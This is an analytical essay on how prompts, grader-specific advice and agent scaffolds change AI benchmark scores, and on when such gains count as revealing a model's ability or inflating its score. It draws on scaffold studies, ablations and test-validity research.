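
Some benchmark organizations keep questions from developers. For ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) uses results that ARC Prize verified on a semi-private set. Developers can't try different wordings of an instruction on questions they don't have, although they could still learn something from repeated official scores.

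### Advice that fits the grader

A random split protects against luck with particular questions, but the two halves still share the same authors, format and grading rules, so an addendum that exploits one of these will raise the score on both halves.

Suppose 10% of FrontierCode's tasks fail only because the model edits an extra file, and one added sentence prevents half of these failures. The score will rise by about 5 points on both the development half and the held-out half. The gain is real in the sense that it would extend to new FrontierCode tasks, but it shows only that the model now avoids extra edits, not whether it has become better at finding bugs. The effect of Anthropic's correction to the simulated telecom customer would likewise appear in both halves of a random split, because both use the same simulated customer.

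One argument for giving such advice is that agents on FrontierCode receive a repository and an issue description, so they may have to guess how strictly the grader treats an extra edit. Another is that many maintainers do dislike unrelated changes. The test would arguably be fairer if every model were told about the rule, but telling only one makes the comparison less fair.

The case is weaker when the grader penalizes good work. DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, uses hidden tests that often fit only one reference solution. Anthropic reviewed Fable 5.1's failures and found that on some ambiguous tasks the model's code checked inputs or raised errors more thoroughly than the task required. These solutions were as valid as the reference or more rigorous, but failed the tests. An instruction to do nothing beyond the literal request would probably raise the DeepSWE score and make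 some of the code worse.

Advice that raises a model's score on one benchmark may lower it on another, even when both are supposed to measure skill in software engineering. The addendum for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified included instructions to be thorough and pay attention to all edge cases. On FrontierCode and DeepSWE, the same instructions could lower the score, because both graders can penalize work that goes beyond the request.

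An evaluator can look for this kind of overfitting by developing an addendum on one benchmark and testing it on another with different authors and a different grader. A gain that appears on both is more likely to reflect better work. But two benchmarks can share a quirk, so a request for brevity might raise scores on both FrontierCode and DeepSWE without improving the patches. The evaluator could check for this by having experienced programmers compare patches written with and without the addendum, without telling them which are which.

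## Agent scaffolds

In an agent test, the scaffold adds tools, memory and retries to the instructions. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 28 points in one experiment and a different model's score by less than one point in another. The large effects seem to come mainly from tools and how the scaffold divides up the work, and much less from the wording of its prompts.

### How a scaffold extends the preamble

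A model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the scaffold therefore has to resend the instructions, the tool descriptions and all past actions at every turn, rebuilding the preamble many times during a task. In coding agents, the scaffold also selects and compresses the history, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). Updating any of these parts can change how an agent behaves even if the model stays the same.

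In an invented example, an agent gets a spreadsheet of a museum's paintings and their artists and has to count the paintings by artists born before 1850.

| Part of the scaffold | Possible use in this task |
|---|---|
| Role prompt | Tell the model to carry out a plan that it has already written |
| Plan | List the artists, look up their birth years, then count the paintings |
| Tools | Open the spreadsheet and search the web |
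| Memory | Keep a file of the birth years found so far |
| Retries | Repeat a search that returned an error |
| Stopping rule | End the run when the model submits a number or reaches 40 turns |

The role prompt and the plan are instructions. They may get the model to work in a better order, but the model needs the search tool to find a fact it doesn't know, such as the birth year of an obscure painter. Retries and a higher turn limit mostly add computation.

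### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark that tests general assistants on multi-step questions that involve browsing the web and reading files.

The baseline was *ReAct*, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. On the museum question, the model might open the spreadsheet, look up each artist in turn and then submit a number.

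In the *planner-actor-rater* scaffold, one model plays three roles. The planner writes a short plan without tools and is told not to solve the task. The actor follows the plan with tools, and its prompt includes the line "Do not repeat actions that previously failed." The rater reviews the answer and either ends the run or sends the answer back with a reason, and the planner then revises the plan.

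The *planner-executor* scaffold has only two phases. The model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. The same model then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. No later step revises the plan, even if it is bad.

Starace ran five models on the 53 Level 1 questions and the 86 harder Level 2 questions in GAIA's public validation set, with three attempts per question. Of 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The table gives accuracy on Level 2 and, for both levels, the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out attempts affected by a software defect.

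| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor | Level 2 gap | Level 1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 points | 25 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 points | 3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 points | 6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 points | 4 points |

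Starace registered several predictions before collecting the data. One was that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1, and Haiku did. Another was that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction on Level 1, where the gap shrank from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. But on Level 2, Opus had the largest gap of all, and Starace concluded that sensitivity does not necessarily decline as models improve.

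The planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct on Level 2 for the three Claude models, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error. The planner-executor scaffold did not do especially well on questions with attached documents, contrary to Starace's expectation, but only 16 questions had such documents.

### What the 28-point gap measures

ReAct ran in its standard version, with a web browser that the model operates step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The 28-point difference for Opus therefore reflects both a change of tools and a change in how the scaffold organizes the work. The browser may also explain why ReAct averaged 22 tool calls on Level 2, compared with 9 for planner-actor-rater and 6 for planner-executor.

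Only the planner-actor-rater and planner-executor scaffolds shared the same tools. On Level 2, their scores differed by 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. On Level 1, they differed by 25 points for Haiku and by no more than 3 for any other model. With the same tools, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, was by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold, as Starace had predicted. The evidence against the prediction comes from comparisons with the baseline, where the tools differed. This post hoc interpretation covers few models, but it leaves little support for the idea that strong models depend more on how a scaffold organizes their work.

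The same comparison shows that organization can greatly affect some models' scores. Haiku did much better with a rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without one. Haiku may have written plans it could not carry out, but the study doesn't establish the cause.

The software defect adds more uncertainty because it ended some attempts. Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that its own software package could not read. This affected only Claude models in the two scaffolds with the search tool. Opus's Level 2 gap is 28 points if these attempts are left out and 14 if they are counted as wrong. The 28-point figure may be too large because the attempts left out were probably harder than average. The error occurred after the evaluation software had removed older material from the context, which happens on long runs, and long runs probably involve harder questions.

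All five models also ran without a reasoning setting, which the evaluation software treats as reasoning switched off. A planning step could help more with reasoning off, since it makes the model write out reasoning that a reasoning model would produce anyway. The gaps may be smaller in normal use.

Finally, chance inflates the difference between the best and worst scores. If each score had an independent error of 2 to 3 points, the best and worst scores from three equally good scaffolds would differ by 3 to 5 points on average. GPT-5.5's gaps of 4 and 6 points are therefore weak evidence that the scaffold affected its scores.

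### Small differences in score and large ones in cost

Vats and Golev found much smaller effects on accuracy in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026). They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. All three scaffolds had nearly the same system prompt and the same four skills, but each kept its own tools, retry rules and way of loading files into the context.

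| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

The largest difference in accuracy for one model was 8 points, or four tasks, with a confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. The intervals for all the smaller differences included zero. The paper's separate breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six pairings, which would widen the largest difference to 10 points.

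OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, even though the agents took similar numbers of turns. The true ratio is probably lower. Goose reported only a single total, which works out to about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold that resends its instructions and a growing history at every turn would normally use far more, so Goose's counter may have missed the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust, although they list differences in token accounting as one possible cause. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode counted tokens the same way, and their token use differed by a factor of 1.4 for Qwen and 1.8 for MiniMax.

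The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Vats and Golev classified 14 of the 100 OpenHands-SDK runs as ending with a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the runs with the other two scaffolds. OpenCode more often ran out of time. Both failures score zero on a benchmark, but a user checking the agent's work would notice the difference.

A larger experiment supports the finding about accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in which attempts succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Kimi K3 used half as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same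 number in all three.

The coding products that companies build for their own models don't necessarily score higher than plain scaffolds either. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's own Triframe scaffold for GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant, although Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate prompts. These products are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, but METR ran them without one, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help.

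### Gains over a baseline and changes in rank

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues examined more benchmarks in *Just a Wrapper?*, using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which usually runs each model in both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. Most of the specialized scaffolds raised accuracy, though some did so only by using many more tokens. In the most extreme cases, a specialized scaffold matched the general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

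The size of these gains depends on the baseline. HAL's general scaffold requires the model to take every action by writing Python code, so a model that does this badly can gain a lot from switching to another scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that many scaffolds would show far larger gains over a baseline without tools. A statement that a scaffold "adds 20 points" is therefore incomplete without a description of the baseline.

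The effects also varied by model. One scaffold helped every model on ScienceAgentBench, but on GAIA the specialized scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others'. Gundlach and colleagues compared the GAIA rankings with and without the specialized scaffold using *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They found a τ of 0.17, which means that two randomly chosen models had about a 58% chance of keeping their order, calculated as (τ + 1)/2, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the rankings stayed largely the same.

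*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings hold up better than absolute scores when scaffolds change. This seems to contradict the GAIA result, but Ndzomga was studying whether a small set of tasks can replace a full benchmark, and treated each pairing of a model and a scaffold as one agent. In one test, he chose the tasks using data from every scaffold except one, then used them to predict the full-benchmark results of agents in the remaining scaffold.

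The best selection methods put 90% of these pairs of agents in the right order (τ = 0.80). They explained only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when one agent was held out at a time and the methods could still learn from others in the same scaffold. Ndzomga picked the best method for each benchmark, so these figures are somewhat inflated. Averaged across methods, τ was 0.73 and explained variation was 50%.

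Both results can be true, because a model in one scaffold may rank the same on 40 tasks as on all 89, yet rank much lower in another scaffold. Ndzomga's finding helps evaluators save money by running fewer tasks, but it doesn't show that a ranking of models in one scaffold holds in another.

### Why the studies differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the tasks require. GAIA questions often depend on information from the web, so how an agent searches matters a great deal. For most coding tasks, a command line is enough to read files, edit them and run tests, and every scaffold in the two coding comparisons had one. Dan and colleagues included a scaffold with only a command line, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well in it as in scaffolds with special tools for reading and editing. Scaffolds can matter even less when a task needs no tools, as with Gringras's safety questions, where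 the two scaffolds that kept the questions whole changed scores by less than a point.

Coding scores sometimes vary more than this. On *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on programming the logic of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26% of the tasks in one scaffold and 44% in another. The gaps on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were probably small partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement.

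Vats and Golev used only 50 tasks, too few to rule out a difference of 18 points between Goose and OpenCode for MiniMax, so their study is weak evidence that scaffolds have no effect on accuracy. The studies also differ in their models' reasoning. Qwen 3.6 Plus always reasons before it acts, whereas Starace's models ran without a reasoning setting and may have depended more on a scaffold that made them plan.

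### Separating instructions from tools and computation

Comparisons of whole scaffolds can't show which part caused a difference in scores, a limitation that Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge in their own data. Researchers can learn more from an *ablation*, in which they remove one part and rerun the test with everything else unchanged.

*SHarP* (2026) tested PaperQA2, an agent that answers questions from scientific papers, with different parts disabled. The agent scored 42% without its system prompt, with no sign of a loss (p = 0.94 in a one-sided test). Its score fell to zero when the paper search tool was disabled. The test had only 50 tasks and one attempt at each, so it could easily have missed a small effect of the prompt, but the effect of the tool is clear.

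The pattern is similar in scaffolds that AI systems have improved automatically. *Harness^2* (2026) describes one that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score across three kinds of task from 72.4 to 80.8. Removing its skills lowered the score by 5.3 points, removing its scripts by 3.7, and removing its other prompt text by 1.5. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the new tools, the long-term memory and the software that manages the agent's context each improved results on their own, but the new system prompt alone made them worse.

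Skills are also text, so written guidance matters in a scaffold. It probably helps most when it gives the model information it lacks, as with the skills and repository instruction files discussed earlier.

Extra computation does not always raise an agent's score. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a module that explores several candidate solutions. The module raised the average number of agent calls on software tasks from 1.1 to 5.7, but the score fell from 73.0 to 71.4. Another module, which kept the agent's progress in files, raised the score to 75.6.

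*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) held tools, prompts and computation constant while changing how many agents worked together and how they communicated. Multiple agents performed up to 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that was easy to divide, and up to 70% worse on a planning task whose steps depended on each other. These are relative changes, so they look larger than differences in points. The way agents are organized therefore affects performance independently of their tools and the amount of computation.

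Removing one part of a scaffold doesn't perfectly isolate its effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that deleting a skill also shortens the context, so an improvement could come from removing the advice or from the extra room. The losses from separate ablations also don't have to add up to the scaffold's total gain, because the parts interact. A planner's instructions are of little use without an executor to follow them, and a rater's verdict only matters if the scaffold allows another attempt.

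On this evidence, an evaluator can attribute a gain to instructions only if the tools, turn limits and number of attempts stayed the same. None of Starace's comparisons held all three constant. Even the two scaffolds with the same tools differed in their prompts and their chances to retry.

### Parts that stop helping

Developers often add a part to a scaffold to make up for a weakness in the current model, and the part can remain after the weakness has gone. Anthropic built an agent for long tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it approached its context limit, so the developers had the scaffold clear the context from time to time. Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, which made the resets unnecessary.

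Fixed rules can also lead evaluators to underestimate a stronger model by preventing it from using a better method. Scaffolds usually put the full result of every tool call into the context. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Opus 4.6 scored 45.3% this way and 61.6% when Anthropic let it write code to filter the results first.

METR describes a run in which Opus 4.5, working in Claude Code, made a four-step plan and identified its solution as poor only at the last step. It submitted the solution anyway instead of trying another approach. Claude Code's prompts encourage to-do lists, which may have made the model less likely to revisit finished steps, but a single run can't establish this.

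*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) measured how much a strong model can help a weaker one by writing a scaffold for it. Across 72 runs, these scaffolds raised the score of GPT-5.4-mini by 27.5 points on average, and the best one raised it from about 49% to 91%. Stronger models had fewer errors to correct, so a scaffold could raise their scores less and was more likely to change answers that were already right.

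Some parts of a scaffold become more useful as models improve. Anthropic tested *compaction*, in which the model summarizes its earlier work so that it can continue past its context limit. On BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% no matter how much compaction the scaffold allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Anthropic attributes the improvement to better choices about what to remember.

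A model may also be unable to take over everything its scaffold does. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained models to reproduce the results of a model working in a scaffold. Models of the same size performed worse than the scaffolded model, but larger models, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also proves, under an assumption from complexity theory, that a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that a model limited to a short chain of thought cannot.

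## Whether the added score belongs to the model

The words "Let's think step by step" raised an older model's score on a set of arithmetic problems by 61 points. A written skill raised success on the flood-risk task in SkillsBench by 67 points. The instruction contains nothing about arithmetic, whereas the skill names the statistical distribution that the task requires. It therefore seems more natural to credit the model with the gain in arithmetic than with the gain on the flood-risk task.

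*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools or training to bring out what a model can do. *Score inflation* means a score is higher than warranted by the claim it is used to support. People commonly argue either that gains from a preamble are successful elicitation or that they are inflation, but neither argument holds for every preamble.

### The argument that a preamble only reveals ability

1. The preamble does not change the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text.
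2. The preamble contains no answers to the test questions.
3. Whatever a correct answer contains that the preamble lacks must come from the model.
4. So the model already had the ability, and the preamble only revealed it.

The weights do stay the same, but this proves little, because they also stay the same when the preamble is an answer key. Most of the argument's appeal comes from a distinction in cognitive science between *competence*, what a system knows, and *performance*, what it does when asked to use that knowledge. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the distinction with infants, who drop their toys, perhaps because of poor motor control rather than ignorance of gravity. When researchers showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support, so they did expect things to fall.

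The puppet show removed an obstacle without teaching the infants anything about gravity. The instruction "Let's think step by step" probably did the same for models that could do each calculation but lost track of the steps when they had to answer immediately.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never learned grammar. This made it safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language and not just the means to speak.

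The main objection is that instructions can supply knowledge without supplying answers. Firestone notes that English speakers who can't follow Mandarin really do lack knowledge of the language. A phrasebook would help them ask for directions in Mandarin, but nobody would say it showed that they already knew the language.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved an extreme version of this point in *Ask, and it shall be given*. They constructed one fixed transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program of simple instructions, such as "write a 1" or "move one cell left", and the transformer carries them out in its chain of thought. The prompt can't be a list of answers, because it is finite and the possible inputs may be infinite, and the transformer can't have memorized the functions, because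 there are infinitely many of them.

Qiu and colleagues built this transformer by hand and assumed exact arithmetic, so the proof doesn't mean that a prompt can get a trained model to do any task. It does refute the general principle that a text without answers can only reveal abilities the model already had. A defender of this principle could correctly reply that the transformer must at least be able to follow a program. But then the score is evidence of that ability, which is much less than an ability to work out how to solve the problem.

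### What it means for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) try to define when a success is evidence of ability. They think most researchers implicitly hold that a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, where the prompt is one of the conditions. This view explains why failing under one prompt doesn't prove inability. But it also implies that a model can add if it reliably answers 57 to the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?"

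Their own definition adds a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying here doesn't imply a mind. It means that doing the task is the best explanation of the output, and Harding and Sharadin suggest two checks:

- The output should change when the problem changes. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model that is obeying the instruction will still answer 57.
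- The output should stay the same when only the wording changes. If "+" becomes "plus", a model that is adding will still answer 57, while a model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 probably won't.

The definition also separates two ways a preamble can help. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples get a model to attempt the intended task, and that a request for written reasoning makes the attempt more likely to succeed.

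The checks can rule out that a model copied its answer from the prompt, but not that it copied its method. A model that follows a procedure in its prompt will still answer correctly when the numbers or the wording change. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the transformer built by Qiu and colleagues can compute every computable function, because a suitable prompt exists for each one. Harding and Sharadin partly solve this problem by allowing for abilities that are specific to one setting. For example, a man who has memorized which of an auctioneer's vases are fakes can do his job for that auctioneer, although he can't detect forgeries in general. To apply this idea to a model, the evaluator would first specify which prompts can occur in the setting of interest.

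### The argument that special advice overstates ordinary use

1. People read a benchmark score as a forecast of how well the model will do similar work for them.
2. In ordinary use, nobody gives the model the special advice.
3. The model scores lower without the advice.
4. So the score with the advice overstates what the model does in ordinary use.

The claim about readers is often true of customers but not of everyone. A safety evaluator may want to know what a determined attacker could get out of a model, and the score without advice is too low for that purpose. Harding and Sharadin separate what a model can do from what its users can do with it. They make this distinction in objecting to HELM, a large evaluation project whose designers treated prompts as part of the user's behavior and declined to tailor them to each model.

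Ordinary users can get the advice too, if a developer builds it into a product. OpenAI says it did this in Codex, with text similar to its FrontierCode message. People who use the same model through other software may not get the advice, and advice about one grader's habits would not belong in any product.

More fundamentally, the lower score may understate the model's ability. The standard prompt is also a preamble, and it can make a test harder in ways unrelated to the task. For example, a model that loses points because a program can't read its answers may do better for a human reader than its score suggests.

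### Points gained or lost for the wrong reason

Psychologists have studied this problem in human tests for decades. They use the term *construct* for the ability or trait that a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Samuel Messick used the term *construct-irrelevant variance* for consistent differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

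Such differences can make a score too low, as when a history exam written in difficult prose underestimates poor readers who know their history, or too high, as when students taking a reading test already know the passage. On a multiple-choice test whose correct options tend to be the longest, the instruction "if unsure, pick the longest option" would raise a model's score although it contains no answers and reveals no knowledge of the subject. The added points would come from a flaw in the test, and the argument about revealed ability leaves out this possibility.

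Prompts can cause much of the variation in a model's scores. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) compared 22 ways of constructing the prompts for fairness benchmarks, with five runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for more of the variation in scores than chance differences between runs did. In several categories, a superficial change to the prompt reversed the direction of a model's apparent bias.

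Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. Skill in explaining mathematics may be irrelevant on a test of mathematical knowledge but relevant on a test of a broader ability that includes communication. The same reasoning can apply to FrontierCode's penalty for editing extra files. A warning about the penalty makes the score more accurate if the score is meant to measure skill at finding bugs, because the penalty is then an irrelevant difficulty. If the score is meant to measure whether a model knows how to prepare a patch that maintainers would accept, the warning gives the model part of the knowledge being tested.

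Research on coaching for admissions tests gives some idea of how instructions might affect scores, using people as a comparison. *Issues of Effectiveness and Equity in the Coaching Controversy* (Messick, 1981) distinguishes three kinds of coaching: one improves the tested abilities, one makes scores more accurate by familiarizing students with the test, and one teaches tricks that make scores too high. *The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 studies and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. A gain of this size need not make a test less useful. In *The effect of coaching on the predictive validity of scholastic aptitude tests*, Allalouf and Ben-Shakhar (1998) randomly assigned applicants to coaching for an Israeli entrance test. Scores rose by about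 a quarter of a standard deviation and predicted later results as well as before. Brookings' *Exam ready* (2025) warns that simple before-and-after comparisons exaggerate the benefit of coaching, since students usually improve on a second attempt anyway. A language model has no such practice effect if each test starts fresh. But the analogy is limited because students keep what a coach teaches them, while a model loses a preamble as soon as someone removes it. *Position* (2025) also argues that a test calibrated on people may not measure the same trait in a language model.

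### Six preambles for one test

Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions about stones dropped from various heights, and its purpose is to measure knowledge of mechanics. Each question gives a height and asks how fast the stone hits the ground, ignoring air resistance. The speed is

v = √(2gh)

where h is the height in meters and g is 9.8 m/s². A stone dropped from 20 meters lands at 19.8 m/s. Some questions give the height in centimeters, and a model that overlooks this will get 99 m/s instead of 9.9 for a drop of 500 cm. The six preambles in the table leave less and less of the work to the model.

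| Preamble | Work left to the model | Who could supply it in practice |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer with one letter" | All the physics and arithmetic | Anyone, but mainly an automatic grader needs it |
| "Check your units" | All the physics and arithmetic | Any user, or the developer of a product |
| A general method: set the energy at the top equal to the energy at the bottom | Recalling the energy formulas and solving for the speed | Someone who recognizes the type of problem |
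| A textbook page that derives the formula for v | Finding the formula and applying it | A user with the book, or a search tool |
| An algorithm: convert to meters, multiply by 19.6, take the square root, pick the nearest option | Unit conversion and arithmetic | Someone who has already solved this type of problem |
| The answer key | Finding the question and copying a letter | Nobody with a new problem |

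If "answer with one letter" raises the score only because the scoring program can now read the answers, the model already knew the physics. The higher score also better predicts how well the model will answer a person who can read an answer in any form. The fact that ordinary users would never write this instruction is therefore not a reason to discount the higher score.

Both arguments are right about the instruction "check your units", because one is about what the model can do and the other is about what it does without a reminder. The model could already convert centimeters without the instruction, but someone who types in only the question will get more wrong answers than the score suggests.

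The general method gives away an important part of the solution, which is to use energy. A higher score still shows that the model knows the energy formulas and can use them, but not that it would have thought of them on its own. Knowing and using the formulas may be exactly the ability that matters to a physics teacher who gives the method to the whole class.

If a model scores higher after reading a textbook page, that is poor evidence that it already knew the formula, since it may have learned the formula from the page rather than been reminded of it. The gain is good evidence that the model can apply a text it has just read, which will matter more to a user whose software can look things up.

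The algorithm is the clearest counterexample to the argument about revealed ability. It contains no answers, yet a model that knew no mechanics could get a perfect score with it. The model would also pass both of Harding and Sharadin's checks, since its answer changes with the height and stays the same if the question says "rock" instead of "stone". But it would fail a question slightly outside the test. If someone throws the stone downward at 5 m/s from 20 meters, it lands at √(5² + 2 × 9.8 × 20), or 20.4 m/s. The algorithm still gives 19.8, while a model that understood the textbook page could add the initial energy and get the right speed.

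A model that copies from the answer key fails even the simpler checks. If the evaluator changes a height so that another option becomes correct, the model will still choose the old letter.

### How much information a text has to add

It is hard to tell from accuracy alone whether the textbook page reminded the model or taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, face the same problem with *fine-tuning*, which changes a model's weights through extra training. As they point out, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training, and scores can rise in both cases. They propose to measure how much usable information the model absorbs:

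information absorbed = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the number of bits needed to encode the first training answer using the model's predictions before it trains on that answer, ℓ₂ is the same for the next answer, and so on. L is the average number of bits per new answer after training. On yes-or-no questions, guessing takes 1 bit per answer. Suppose two models start by guessing and end at 0.1 bits per answer. If one keeps guessing for 100 examples before it improves, it has absorbed 100 × 0.9, or 90 bits. If the other improves after five, it has absorbed 4.5 bits and more likely had the ability already.

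The measure was designed for training, but the same reasoning applies to prompts. The less a prompt has to add, the more of the answer must come from the model. But a prompt's length is a poor guide to how much it adds. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about a rule, and the name "Log-Pearson Type III" was probably a large part of what the models in the flood task were missing.

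### Advice that the model writes itself

Suppose the model writes the textbook page from memory, without a search tool or an answer key, and then takes the test with that page in its prompt. The page contains no physics from outside the model, so a higher score is a clear case of elicitation. The model would deserve credit for the added score even if the prompt contained a complete algorithm, as long as the model had worked it out itself.

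Someone who selects among the model's drafts can still add outside information. Medprompt, for instance, used an answer key to filter GPT-4's explanations, so its examples depended partly on that key. Selecting drafts by their scores on the test itself is worse. Choosing one of 20 drafts conveys at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, far too little to teach a model physics. Yet in the earlier calculation for GPQA Diamond, choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts inflated the score by 3.6 points or more. Part of the winning draft's score would therefore be luck, even if the model wrote every word of it.

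Advice that a model writes for itself can also be bad, as in SkillsBench, where self-written skills lowered scores. If a stronger model writes the advice, the gain comes from both models. A user who asks a single question benefits from self-written notes only if the product adds the extra step of writing them, which takes time and money. The argument about ordinary use therefore still applies to products without that step.

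### METR's three kinds of failure

Evaluators can also approach the problem from the other direction, by asking why a model failed and whether they should correct for it. METR's guidelines for testing dangerous autonomous abilities aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its prompts, tools or training. They divide failures into three groups:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks and say little about ability. For example, a bug in the scaffold may cut off the end of the task instructions. The evaluator should fix these failures even when they appear in the final test.
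- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator should try to overcome them on development tasks but leave any that remain in the final test.
- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could lead to mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator may either fix such failures in the final test or work on them beforehand and accept the rest.

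Under the guidelines, a failure caused by missing knowledge is spurious if a few generally useful facts would fix it, such as today's date or how the tools work. The evaluator can put those facts into the prompt for every task. If the model needs a hint for one particular task, the failure is real. This distinction fits the six preambles. In a physics test, "Check your units" would probably belong with the general facts, while the algorithm for falling stones would be a hint.

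Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and ten of its failures happen because its instructions were cut off. The evaluator fixes the bug and reruns those ten tasks, and the agent completes six of them, which raises its score to 66%. If the evaluator had mistaken the ten failures for real ones, the score would have stayed at 60%, which is too low. The score would be too high, at 71%, if the evaluator fixed the bug but also dismissed five genuine reasoning errors as bugs and counted them as successes. The guidelines also permit counting spurious failures as successes without a rerun. Here that would give 70%, which overstates the result because the agent fails four of the ten tasks even with complete instructions.

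A single failure is often hard to classify. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends looking for stable patterns across groups of similar questions, because one wrong answer may come from chance, ambiguous wording or a problem with reading the answer. METR similarly suggests that spurious failures in an agent's behavior should recur in the same direction, and that an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct them. METR based its three groups of failures on its experience with evaluations and had not tested whether failures divide this way.

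The corrected score suits METR's purpose, because an attacker who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. It poorly predicts how well the model will work for a customer who uses it as sold, with its refusals.

### Inflation relative to a claim

Inflation is therefore best defined relative to what someone says the score shows:

inflation = reported score − score under the conditions of the claim

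A claim's conditions include the questions, the tools, the amount of computation and who writes the preamble. A preamble is compatible with the claim if someone working under those conditions could supply it without knowing the answers, and if the model still does all the work that the claim credits to it.

Suppose a model scores 60% on the falling-stone test with the question alone, 70% with "check your units" and 95% with the algorithm, and its developer reports 70%.

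| Claim about how often the answer will be right | Score under those conditions | Inflation of the reported 70% |
|---|---|---|
| For a user who types in only the question | 60% | 10 points |
| For a user of a product that adds the reminder about units | 70% | None |
| For a user who supplies the algorithm | 95% | −25 points |

The negative figure in the last row is an *elicitation gap*, the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. The 95% would itself be badly inflated as a measure of the model's knowledge of mechanics, because the algorithm does the work credited to that knowledge.

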